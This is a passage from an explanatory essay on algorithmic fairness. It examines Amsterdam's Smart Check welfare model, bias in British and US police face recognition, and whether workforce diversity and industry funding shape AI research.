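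Even a crude category can reveal a large disparity, as a recent Dutch case shows. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes an internal analysis at the national benefits agency, UWV, that sorted 1,682 case files from the fraud unit by whether the surname looked Dutch. In the region around Amsterdam and Utrecht, people with non-Dutch surnames made up 44% of the files but received 74% of the fines, more than three and a half times as many fines per person as those with Dutch surnames. In the southern district, the figures were 36% and 71%.

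Surnames are a poor guide to background. A Moroccan-born woman who took her Dutch husband's name would count as Dutch, and random mistakes of this kind tend to shrink a measured gap. The figures don't show whether staff punished the same conduct more harshly, because the analysis didn't match similar cases. The crude measurement still detected a gap, but people with authority didn't act on it for months. The agency's board had the analysis from December, yet the agency never carried out the further research it recommended. The story became public in October only because two news outlets obtained confidential documents and interviewed more than ten current and former staff.

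### Surveys of the research

Proponents of the power approach also claim that researchers usually take the larger decisions as given. Two surveys of the literature bear on this claim. Blodgett and her colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language software and found that the papers' reasons for studying bias were often vague, and that their methods often didn't match those reasons. Ovalle and colleagues, in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023), reviewed 30 papers on AI fairness that discuss intersectionality, the idea that hierarchies such as race and sex work together. Most of the papers reduced it to comparing a metric across more subgroups. When they discussed power at all, it was mostly power within the process of building an AI system.

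The largest count is in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, which collected every paper from the first four years (2018 to 2021) of two leading AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, and analysed 526 of them. The analysis covered each paper's abstract, introduction and closing sections. Two people independently labelled 91% of the papers and almost always agreed.

About 40% of the papers did not mention any effect of AI systems on particular people or groups. Another 31% mentioned unequal effects only in passing, and most of those did not name the groups affected. But the share that engaged seriously with unequal effects rose from 12% in 2018 to 37% in 2021, while the share that ignored the subject fell from 61% to 29%. Just over half of all the papers dealt with a real application or real people.

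The authors also found that in many papers, researchers used the COMPAS data to demonstrate a new fairness method without asking how police and courts decide who counts as a reoffender, or whether improving tools like COMPAS would do more harm than good.

These counts are fair evidence that much early research on fairness was abstract. They are weaker evidence about power, because the labels recorded whether a paper discussed unequal effects, and a paper can do that thoroughly without addressing who owns the system. High agreement between annotators shows only that they applied the same guidelines. Someone with different politics might have called one paper modest, but the annotators labelled it "inadequate" because it modelled affirmative action in college admissions without accounting for past inequity, a limit stated in the paper.

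### Amsterdam's welfare experiment

Few organisations have tried as hard as Amsterdam to make a system fair before using it. In 2019 the city began work on Smart Check, software that would decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The city had reason to be careful, because that year the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

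An investigation can be hard on a welfare applicant even if it finds nothing. Officials can demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes, and payments may arrive late. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of Amsterdam's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors with Smart Check, which it estimated would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

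The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out nationality, sex and age. They trained the model on about 3,400 earlier investigations, so it learned from what caseworkers had found suspicious and what investigators had then decided. The city admitted that these labels were open to interpretation.

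Amsterdam then had to choose a fairness metric. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the first version of the model performed on several of them.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants wrongly flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
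| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The metrics in the first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the one in the last row suggests bias against Dutch applicants. The city chose the metric in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the last metric as a measure of efficiency that revealed little about harm to vulnerable groups.

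The choice was humane, but wrongly flagging the same share of each group would still have put blameless non-Dutch applicants at greater risk. The figures imply that about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants and 53% of the Dutch ones had done nothing worth investigating. If the city had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of all applicants in each group, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would have faced a 37% chance of investigation, compared with 28% for a blameless Dutch applicant.

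In the first tests, which used past applications and affected no one, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then took the unusual step of running the same test on its caseworkers, and found that they were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

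To correct the model, the data team changed how much each past case counted in training. For people with non-Western nationalities, applications with real problems counted for less and applications without them counted for more. The team did the reverse for people with Western nationalities. The new model wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as the groups' base rates would predict. The correction also made the model worse for full-time parents, whom it had already been more likely to flag wrongly. The city's own bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

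#### The clients' council

The consultancy Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its personal data commission all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates who advise the city on welfare, opposed it. City staff presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021 and met it twice more. They dropped some variables, including age, in response to its comments. In March 2022 its members still wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". They added that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone was disproportionate.

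Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the whole council would never have agreed, because its members felt so strongly about the benefits system. The city went ahead without giving elected councillors a vote, and they heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, also objected. He warned that evening out errors by nationality could leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to those in certain neighbourhoods, and that this would be hard to notice. He also doubted that a city has the right to use data about people's past to judge how they will behave.

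#### The pilot

In 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications. (The national Algorithm Register's entry, *Researchworthiness*, dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August.) The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications with real problems. Bias returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

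Nobody has fully explained this. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people on benefits, so the city had probably set the threshold for flagging too low. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. Lighthouse Reports finds the reversal harder to explain. Some of it may be chance, because there were so few applications.

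De Koning wanted another year to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot, and later said he would have found it very hard to justify a system with "enormous bias". The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city went back to relying on the caseworkers whom its own test had found to be biased. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists fairer treatment and better detection among its advantages.

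#### What each side can claim

Supporters of measurement can say Amsterdam's tests worked. They found one bias before the system affected anyone and another within months of its launch, and the city stopped using it. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Amsterdam's tests also produced the first figures on bias among its caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said its members had always known the existing process was discriminatory, but the city had no figures until it built an alternative.

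Supporters of the power approach can point to who was able to stop the project. The people it would affect asked the city to end it in March 2022, but the city carried on for another 20 months and stopped only because the model did badly on the city's chosen metrics. Had the model passed, the city would presumably have kept using it, even though the council's argument about proportionality would have been just as good. However, the council also objected that the system might discriminate, and measurement was needed to show that it did.

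People who favour a race-blind approach can also point to this case. The designers used nationality to adjust the model, and the live version then treated Dutch applicants worse, though we don't know that the adjustment caused this. But the race-blind remedy of leaving nationality out also failed here, since the first model did not use nationality and still wrongly flagged non-Western nationals far more often.

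### What richer metrics could capture

Better metrics could have included some of what Amsterdam's missed. Kasy and Abebe describe an audit that starts with the outcomes people care about, such as income or time in jail. For Smart Check, these might have been weeks of delayed payment, home visits and new debts. The auditor then chooses a measure of inequality and a population, estimates how being flagged affects each kind of applicant, and compares the new system with the old one. Such an audit would have taken the caseworkers' bias into account from the start. If the population were all residents, it could also count people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. De Zwart thinks the city should be looking for these people instead.

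This would partly answer Narayanan, who argues that the statistical properties of an algorithm have at best a "nebulous" relationship with what happens to people, but it needs far more data than a count of wrong flags. De Zwart's worry about migrant women is measurable in principle, but dividing 1,600 applications equally by sex, nationality and parenthood leaves only 200 people in each of the eight groups. At their usual rate, caseworkers would flag about 14 people in each group, too few to detect any but the largest differences.

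Other gaps would remain even with unlimited data. One of the 15 facts Smart Check used was the number of addresses an applicant had on file. Suppose migrants move more often because landlords offer them only short leases. A statistician can measure how much of the gap comes from addresses, but still has to decide, however many variables are added, whether to treat addresses as a neutral sign of risk or as part of the disadvantage of being a migrant. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this is a judgement about what the group's position in society is and which parts of it are wrong.

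A metric also can't settle whether the city was entitled to overrule the Participation Council. An auditor could usefully record how often officials consult the people affected and how often they change course. But whether those people should have a veto is a question about legitimate authority, and either side could cite the same record.

The Dutch debate now involves both kinds of question. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on risk profiling by government algorithms, arguing in part that there is strikingly little evidence that they work (van Trigt, *Amnesty International*, 2026). By contrast, public service agencies call automated risk selection essential as long as they use it with care (NPD, *Bestuurlijke reactie op Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, 2026). In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't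 fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts says it is hard to decide whether to stop using such systems altogether, and suggests that preventing fraud might be better than detecting it. Trials like Amsterdam's can test whether these systems find more errors than caseworkers do. Even if a system did, the city would still have to decide how many honest applicants it may investigate to find those errors, and whether applicants get a say in that number.

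## Does more accurate face recognition help the people it used to misidentify?

Police who use face recognition to find suspects have to make a choice much like Amsterdam's, because a setting that finds more suspects usually flags more innocent people too. The software has also tended to make more mistakes about Black faces. Supporters of the measurement approach want engineers to close that gap, since a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest. Some critics don't want it closed. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), the programmer Nabil Hassein saw no reason to support technology that helps the state recognise and watch Black people. Zoé Samudzi argued in the Daily Beast in 2019 that Black people gain nothing by becoming as visible as everyone else to software that police will use against them.

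The two sides have different people in mind. Someone arrested because software confused him with a burglar would have been better off with more accurate software, but accuracy hurts a protester whom police pick out of a crowd. How many people are in each position depends on how a search works, whom the police search for and what they do with the results.

### How a face search works

*Gender Shades* tested software that guesses a person's sex, but police mostly want to identify people. In a retrospective search, an officer starts with a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a security camera. The software scores how similar the face is to each photograph in a database of people the police can name. It then lists the photographs with the highest scores, and an officer decides whether any of them shows the same person. The police can set the length of the list and the match threshold,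 the lowest score a photograph needs to be listed.

Suppose a camera films a burglar, and the software gives his own police photograph a similarity score of 0.86 and a stranger's 0.83. With a threshold of 0.80, the officer sees both men, at 0.85 only the burglar, and at 0.90 neither. The officer can't choose the ideal threshold in advance, because the scores vary from one search to the next. Raising it removes strangers from the lists but also removes some of the people police are looking for. If the burglar has never been arrested, his photograph isn't in the database, and everyone on the list is the wrong person.

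A threshold is also meaningful only for the product it belongs to. Essex Police said it would set its live cameras at 0.6 or above to get equal error rates. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that campaigners pointed out this number came from tests of another company's software. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reported in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that Essex later paused its use of the cameras after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias.

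### The test of Britain's police database

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs, which officers take when they detain someone, and they make around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an official test. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory, a government laboratory, which published the full results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The researchers photographed 401 volunteers, who were police cadets or came from agencies for actors and extras. They then searched for the volunteers among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women.

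In 3,513 searches, the volunteer's photograph was in the database. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches, the volunteer was not in the database, so any result was a false match.

| Volunteers | Searches with a false match, threshold 0.8 | Searches with a false match, threshold 0.9 | Right person found, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
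| White | 0.04% | 0% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0% | 87% |

At 0.8, almost all false matches for Black volunteers involved women. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The White rate can reflect at most one or two false matches, so the exact ratio between the Black and White rates is unreliable, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

At a threshold of 0.9, the false matches disappeared, but a different racial gap appeared. The software now missed 13% of the Black volunteers who were in the database, 9% of the White ones and 2% of the Asian ones. A missed match helps a guilty suspect, but it harms the family of an unidentified dead person or a victim whose attacker stays free.

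The National Physical Laboratory also explains that a false match in a retrospective search usually puts at risk someone whose photograph the police already hold, and does not directly affect the unknown person in the picture. A group that police arrest more often will have more members in the database, and so more people at risk, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. Computer Weekly cites one biometrics commissioner's finding that the database contains "hundreds of thousands" of unlawfully kept photographs, and a former commissioner's estimate of several million. *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, by Wilding and Milmo, reported that many people in the database had never been charged with a crime. Deleting those photographs would protect the people in them from false matches without any change to the software.

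### A remedy that lasted a month

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report from internal documents, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for a match, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the next month.

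The police had a real interest at stake, but the drop from 56% to 14% doesn't measure its size, because it counts possible matches, right or wrong. In the laboratory test, a threshold of 0.9 lost only about 8% of correct matches, though the loss would probably be greater with blurred pictures from security cameras. Few searches seem to produce a useful result at any rate. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches or leads from 4,006 searches of two databases, about 2%. If searches elsewhere are similar, most of the possible matches that police lost were wrong.

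The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold they had gone back to. The Home Office says the operational setting finds more than 99% of people in the database. At a threshold of 0.9 the figure was 91.9%, so the police were evidently using a lower one. The ICO said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias until late November 2025, despite its regular meetings with the Home Office and police bodies.

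This is good evidence for the power approach. Researchers had measured the gap correctly, and changing a setting would have greatly reduced it. The organisation that benefited from the lower threshold had the authority to restore it, while the people in the database had no say in the decision. But as in Amsterdam, the critics needed measurements to show that the system was biased.

The bias was also not technically hard to reduce. The police database used version 5.5 of the software when version 5.9 was available, and the manufacturer says its upgrades have significantly reduced bias (Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The government has since chosen a replacement from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a range of thresholds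 at which this software found every volunteer and made no false matches, so there was no gap between groups.

That is a large improvement, although the real error rate is unlikely to be zero. If software makes no false matches in 3,914 searches, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,300. The police database also holds about a hundred times as many photographs as the test did, so a search is much more likely to find a stranger who resembles the suspect. The volunteers' pictures were in focus and showed the whole face, unlike many stills from security cameras. The right threshold may differ for poor pictures. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, police can consider changing the settings later "as a matter of operational policy", so the people who reversed the last correction could reverse this one too.

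### What officers do with a match

The government's main defence of the old software was that people check its results. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigator reviews the match, and both are supposed to look for other evidence before anyone acts. According to the police chiefs, no force had reported a wrongful arrest from a database search as of November 2025.

Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, 26, for a burglary in a city he had never visited, after software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. Thames Valley Police later wrote to him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. The force denied racial profiling, saying officers had looked at the pictures themselves before arresting him, which means the human check took place and failed.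 When software picks out the most similar face among 19 million, the officer has to make a hard comparison, and an officer who believes the software is reliable may not look very critically.

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces, published a report on retrospective searches in November 2026. Police made 291,341 of these searches in the year to March, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). An officer therefore had to decide whether to pursue someone in about 216,000 searches. The share was 56% before the threshold was raised, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of search.

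The inspectors found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead and not evidence. Others acted without making enough further enquiries, and in a small number of cases this "led to inappropriate investigative action" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026). Some users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that police did not always log their searches. Without a log, a person who becomes a suspect because of a false match may never learn why, and an auditor can't count how often this happens.

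### Who gets checked in South Wales

Officers in South Wales also use face recognition on the street. An officer photographs someone with a phone, and the software compares the picture with custody photographs and other databases. Here the person photographed bears the risk of a false match.

Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, obtained South Wales Police's records for 2025. Ethnic minority people made up 24% of those checked but about 7% of the area's population, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). To see how this affects errors, suppose the area has 100,000 residents, officers make 1,000 checks, and the software gives a false match in 5% of checks regardless of the person's race.

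| | Ethnic minority residents | Other residents |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 7,000 | 93,000 |
| Checks | 240 | 760 |
| False matches | 12 | 38 |
| False matches per 10,000 residents | 17 | 4 |

An audit of this software would find equal error rates, yet an ethnic minority resident would be about four times as likely to suffer a false match. In general,

false matches per resident = checks per resident × false matches per check

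Engineers can change only the last term, the error rate. If they cut it from 5% to 1%, false matches would fall to about 3.4 per 10,000 ethnic minority residents and 0.8 per 10,000 other residents. That would be much better for everyone, but the ratio would still be about four. To equalise the burden by engineering alone, they would have to make the error rate for ethnic minority people a quarter of the rate for everyone else.

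The records don't prove that officers chose people because of their race. Officers made some of the checks to find missing people, help someone at risk of harm, or identify the dead, and the area's population figures don't include visitors to Cardiff. Another comparison uses arrests instead of population. Ethnic minority people made up 11% of those arrested in the area, and relative to that figure, officers checked them about two and a half times as often as other people. But arrests partly reflect whom officers choose to stop, so this comparison could hide some bias as well as correct for real differences.

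The force replied that it makes few checks and decides each one individually. It scanned 257 adults and 14 children in 2025, so 24% is about 65 people. Picking 271 people at random from those the force arrests would give about 30, and almost never 65. The number of checks is also likely to grow. Merseyside Police has put a similar tool on 125 officers' phones in one pilot area, and West Yorkshire planned to introduce one in 2026, according to Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps*.

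According to Computer Weekly, South Wales Police says its use of the technology has never led to a wrongful arrest. If that is true, the technology has not caused more wrongful arrests among the area's ethnic minority residents. But officers have still stopped them and photographed their faces about four times as often, and improving the software would not change that.

### The 2026 legal framework

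British law has included few rules on when police may use live face recognition, which compares passers-by on camera with a watchlist. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, partly because no clear guidance limited where officers could use it or whom they could put on the watchlist (Biometric Update's *Live biometric facial recognition use by South Wales Police ruled unlawful*). By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales had live systems, according to POST, Parliament's research office.

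On 4 November 2026 the government announced a new legal framework in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). To address accuracy, the framework will require independent testers to check police technologies for bias by age, sex and race. It will also limit use by requiring police to show that their use is proportionate and based on intelligence, so that they use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in an area. A new watchdog will be able to seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules.

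The limit suits live cameras better than the other uses. Police can sensibly ask whether a wanted person might be nearby before parking a camera van in a shopping street. That question doesn't help an officer decide which people to photograph with a phone, or which crimes are serious enough to justify searching 19 million faces. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plan but asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, who would decide whether a use was acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The government has yet to put the bill before Parliament.

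Hassein and Samudzi might say that the announcement confirms their fears. The Home Office describes the replacement software as "without bias" and will offer it to police forces from 2027. It has also spent £11 million to triple the number of vans with live cameras, and better test results make that expansion easier to defend. The government can also point to 173 arrests in six months from fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, including arrests of people wanted for rape and kidnap. It adds that crime there fell by 10.5%, but a fall in one area doesn't show that the cameras caused it. Victims of those crimes live in the same neighbourhoods as the people under surveillance, and some will want the cameras.

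### Evidence from the United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software that companies submit, and its results still show large differences between demographic groups. According to a Federation of American Scientists figure cited by CaraComp, even the top-performing system in March 2025 falsely matched women over 65 born in West Africa at 358 times the rate for men between 35 and 50 born in Eastern Europe. This ratio compares extreme groups and doesn't show how common errors are. If the men's rate were one in 10 million comparisons, the women's would be about one in 28,000.

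The industry makes a similar point. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites a product from NIST's 2019 tests with a false match rate ten times higher for Black women than for White men, and notes that the higher rate was still only 0.1%. That rate is reassuring when a phone compares a face with one stored picture, but a police search compares a face with every photograph in the database. At 0.1%, a search of a million photographs of people from the same group would produce about 1,000 false matches, and at 0.01% about 100. Police can use much stricter settings, but then they miss more suspects, and the British case shows that they may not accept that.

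In the best-known American wrongful arrest based on such a search, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a poor-quality still from the shop's video to his old driving licence photograph, and police held him for about 30 hours. The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests of this kind by January 2025, most of them of Black people. The true number is probably higher, since police often don't disclose that they used the software. Eight cases are too few to show how much of the racial imbalance came from the software's errors and how much came from who the police were looking for.

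Better software might have spared Williams from arrest. A proper investigation would have too, because nobody had established where he was at the time of the theft. In a 2024 settlement with him, Detroit police agreed not to arrest anyone based only on a face search or on a photo line-up that followed from one. The software can still be wrong, but police need independent evidence before they arrest the person it identifies.

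*Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compared American cities and found that the gap between Black and White arrest rates was larger where police used face recognition. This fits the arithmetic from South Wales, but it's weak evidence that the software caused the gap. Police departments choose whether to adopt the technology, and those that do may already differ in size, budget or how they police Black neighbourhoods. City-level arrest totals also don't show which arrests began with a face search. If a department makes 10,000 arrests a year and 100 of them start that way, those 100 can't account for much of a large gap in the total. Even if the software did cause part of the gap, the comparison couldn't separate false matches from correct matches of people whom police searched for more often.

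Immigration enforcement is the hardest case for those who see accuracy as the solution. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that US immigration agents were using a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to scan people's faces on the street and search government records. According to its reports, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the photographs, including those of citizens, for 15 years. Representative Bennie Thompson said officials had told lawmakers that agents could treat a match as definitive and disregard a birth certificate. That September the Supreme Court suspended an order that barred agents around Los Angeles from stopping people solely because of factors such as their apparent ethnicity, language or type of work.

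More accurate software would help a citizen whom the app mistakes for someone else, but not an undocumented worker, because a correct match can get them deported. People disagree about whether that is a harm or the law working as it should, and accuracy tests can't settle the question. A Latino citizen whom agents repeatedly stop and scan has a complaint either way, and perfectly accurate software wouldn't resolve it.

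### Accuracy and limits compared

We can compare the two remedies in an imaginary city with two groups of equal size. Without restrictions, officers check 4,000 people from group B and 1,000 from group A each year. Restrictions that require officers to record a specific reason and get a supervisor's approval reduce this to 300 people from group B and 200 from group A. The inaccurate software falsely matches 5% of the people checked from group B and 1% from group A, while the accurate software falsely matches 0.1% from either group.

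| | Checks (B / A) | False matches (B / A) |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate, unrestricted | 4,000 / 1,000 | 200 / 10 |
| Accurate, unrestricted | 4,000 / 1,000 | 4 / 1 |
| Inaccurate, restricted | 300 / 200 | 15 / 2 |
| Accurate, restricted | 300 / 200 | Fewer than 1 / fewer than 1 |

In this example, better accuracy prevents more false matches than restrictions do, though other numbers could reverse that. It spares group B 196 false matches a year, along with the arrests and questioning that might have followed. It doesn't reduce the other 3,800 checks on group B, in which the software made no mistake. Only limits on use can reduce those checks, stop police from identifying people at a protest, or make them delete photographs of people they never charged. Limits can also prevent some harm from the remaining errors, as Detroit's rule about independent evidence does.

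The comparison suggests that leaving the software inaccurate is a poor way to protect people. It would work only if police refused to use software that made mistakes. Essex did stop for a while, but forces across Britain searched the national database for more than a year after their chiefs knew about the bias. For people whom police already search for, inaccurate software with no restrictions on its use is the worst of the four cases. Hassein and Samudzi have a stronger argument when they object to adding Black faces to a surveillance system that has no limits, because accuracy then removes one of the few arguments that have made police hesitate.

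It's harder to choose between accurate software without restrictions and inaccurate software with them. If most checks help find missing children, the benefit of 4,000 checks on group B may outweigh the harm of four false matches. If most checks are on people walking home, many residents would prefer the restricted software, even though its 300 checks produce 15 false matches. But written restrictions alone won't keep the number of checks that low. British police already had a rule that a match is only a lead, and inspectors still found investigators who had never heard of it.

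## Do builders and funders shape what is built and studied?

Police chiefs chose the thresholds for their face searches, but only after engineers had built the software and someone had paid for the research behind it. Many people hope to improve those earlier decisions by hiring a more diverse workforce, because people from the groups a system affects may notice problems that their colleagues miss. Others worry that companies use their money to steer research towards questions that suit them, which could be true or false whether or not a more diverse workforce helps.

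### Who works in AI

Good figures on the race of people who build AI are scarce. In 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reported that Black people made up 2.5% of Google's workforce and 4% of both Facebook's and Microsoft's. These figures covered all employees, not just those working on AI. Stanford's AI Index for 2021 found that 2.4% of the US residents who completed AI doctorates in 2019 were Black and 3.2% were Hispanic. Google, Meta and Microsoft stopped publishing their yearly diversity figures in 2025, and the EEOC has voted to scrap its EEO-1 workforce report. Outsiders therefore have little basis for describing the racial makeup of the teams that build today's leading models.

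*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which the engineers were 52% East Asian, 28% White, 15% Indian and only about 5% Black or Latino. Even so, the group was slightly more diverse than American software engineers as a whole. A workforce can be mostly non-White and still include very few people from the groups that audits of hiring and policing software focus on most.

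### Do diverse programmers write fairer code?

Cowgill's team had about 400 machine-learning engineers each write a program that predicted people's maths test scores from the kind of facts found in a job application, and then apply it to 20,000 new people. Most of the engineers were taking an intensive university course, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. The researchers knew the new people's real scores, so they could check every prediction. They also tested the programs on pairs of candidates who were identical except for their sex.

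The engineers were randomly divided into four groups:

- One group received biased training data, in which the people were not typical of those the program would later assess. An employer has this problem if it has performance records only for the people it chose to hire.
- Another received data without this problem.
- A third received the biased data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
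- The last received the biased data, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting for it.

Cowgill and colleagues found that the data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working longer and responding more to incentives when they had it. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most didn't understand it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

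The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people who scored low on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs. They did find a different benefit of diversity. Two men's programs tended to make similar errors, so averaging their predictions helped less than averaging a man's and a woman's. If each program's errors have variance σ² and the correlation between them is ρ, then

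variance of the averaged error = σ² × (1 + ρ)/2

Averaging reduces the variance by 10% when the correlation is 0.8 and by 30% when it is 0.4 (both correlations are illustrative). This is a reason to hire a mixed team even if no group is fairer than another. But it helps only if the company combines programs that people wrote separately, and averaging can't remove a bias that both programs learned from the same data.

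The experiment is a weak test of whether racial diversity matters. About 20 of the 400 engineers (5 per cent) were Black or Latino, or roughly five in each group, and the paired candidates differed in sex but not race. A moderate difference between Black and White engineers could easily have gone unnoticed.

It also couldn't test whether a diverse workforce would choose different projects, because everyone had the same assignment. Nobody could refuse it, choose a different outcome to predict or ask whether an employer should predict maths scores at all. Buolamwini has said that she began the research that led to *Gender Shades* after face-detection software failed to find her face until she put on a white mask. That is only one case, but it suggests that who the researchers are can affect which faults anyone looks for, even if their backgrounds have little effect on how they write code.

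### Presence without control

Even when researchers choose their own questions, their employer may be able to stop them from publishing the answers. Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist and Buolamwini's co-author on *Gender Shades*, led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models, including the energy needed to train them and the racist and sexist text they learn from. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She replied with a list of conditions and said that if Google couldn't meet them, she would discuss a leaving date. In December Google told her it was accepting her resignation immediately.

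Gebru says that Google fired her, and *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) also describes her departure as a firing. Google said the paper did not meet the company's standards and ignored research on how to reduce the problems it described. Peer reviewers for the AI ethics conference FAccT accepted the paper, and it came out in March 2021. By then Google had also fired Mitchell, saying she had broken its security rules.

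One dispute doesn't show how companies usually treat their critics. At Google, Gebru and Mitchell also helped invent model cards, short documents that report how well a model works for different groups, which many developers have since adopted. But Google kept the right to decide what its researchers could publish. Hiring more Black researchers would not have changed that, but a contract guaranteeing researchers' freedom to publish might have.

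Representation can also fail because the people included have different interests from those left out. In *Elite Capture* (2022), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò uses the term for cases where the better-off members of a group steer projects or resources meant for the whole group towards their own aims. He criticises the habit of deferring to whichever member of a marginalised group happens to be present. People usually reach positions of influence through selective universities and jobs, so they may know little about the lives of those they are supposed to speak for. For example, a Black engineer with a doctorate has probably never been screened for a call-centre job with a personality game.

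Táíwò wants people to spend less effort on choosing who speaks in the room where decisions are made and more on building institutions that answer to those outside it, though he doesn't say that who is in the room is unimportant. One of his examples is Flint, Michigan, where officials dismissed residents' complaints about their water. The residents organised and worked with scientists, whose tests found dangerous amounts of lead. The residents got the measurement they needed because they had a say in what the scientists tested, which is different from having a Flint resident on the water company's staff.

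His argument gives a reason to doubt that diverse hiring is enough, but it doesn't measure how often elite capture happens in AI. To find out, researchers could compare what Black engineers and Black job applicants want from a hiring tool. If the two groups largely agreed, the engineers could reasonably represent the applicants on that subject.

### What highly cited papers value

The second claim, that money steers research, needs evidence about what researchers study and who pays them. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (FAccT 2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues examined 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences by what the writers presented as desirable.

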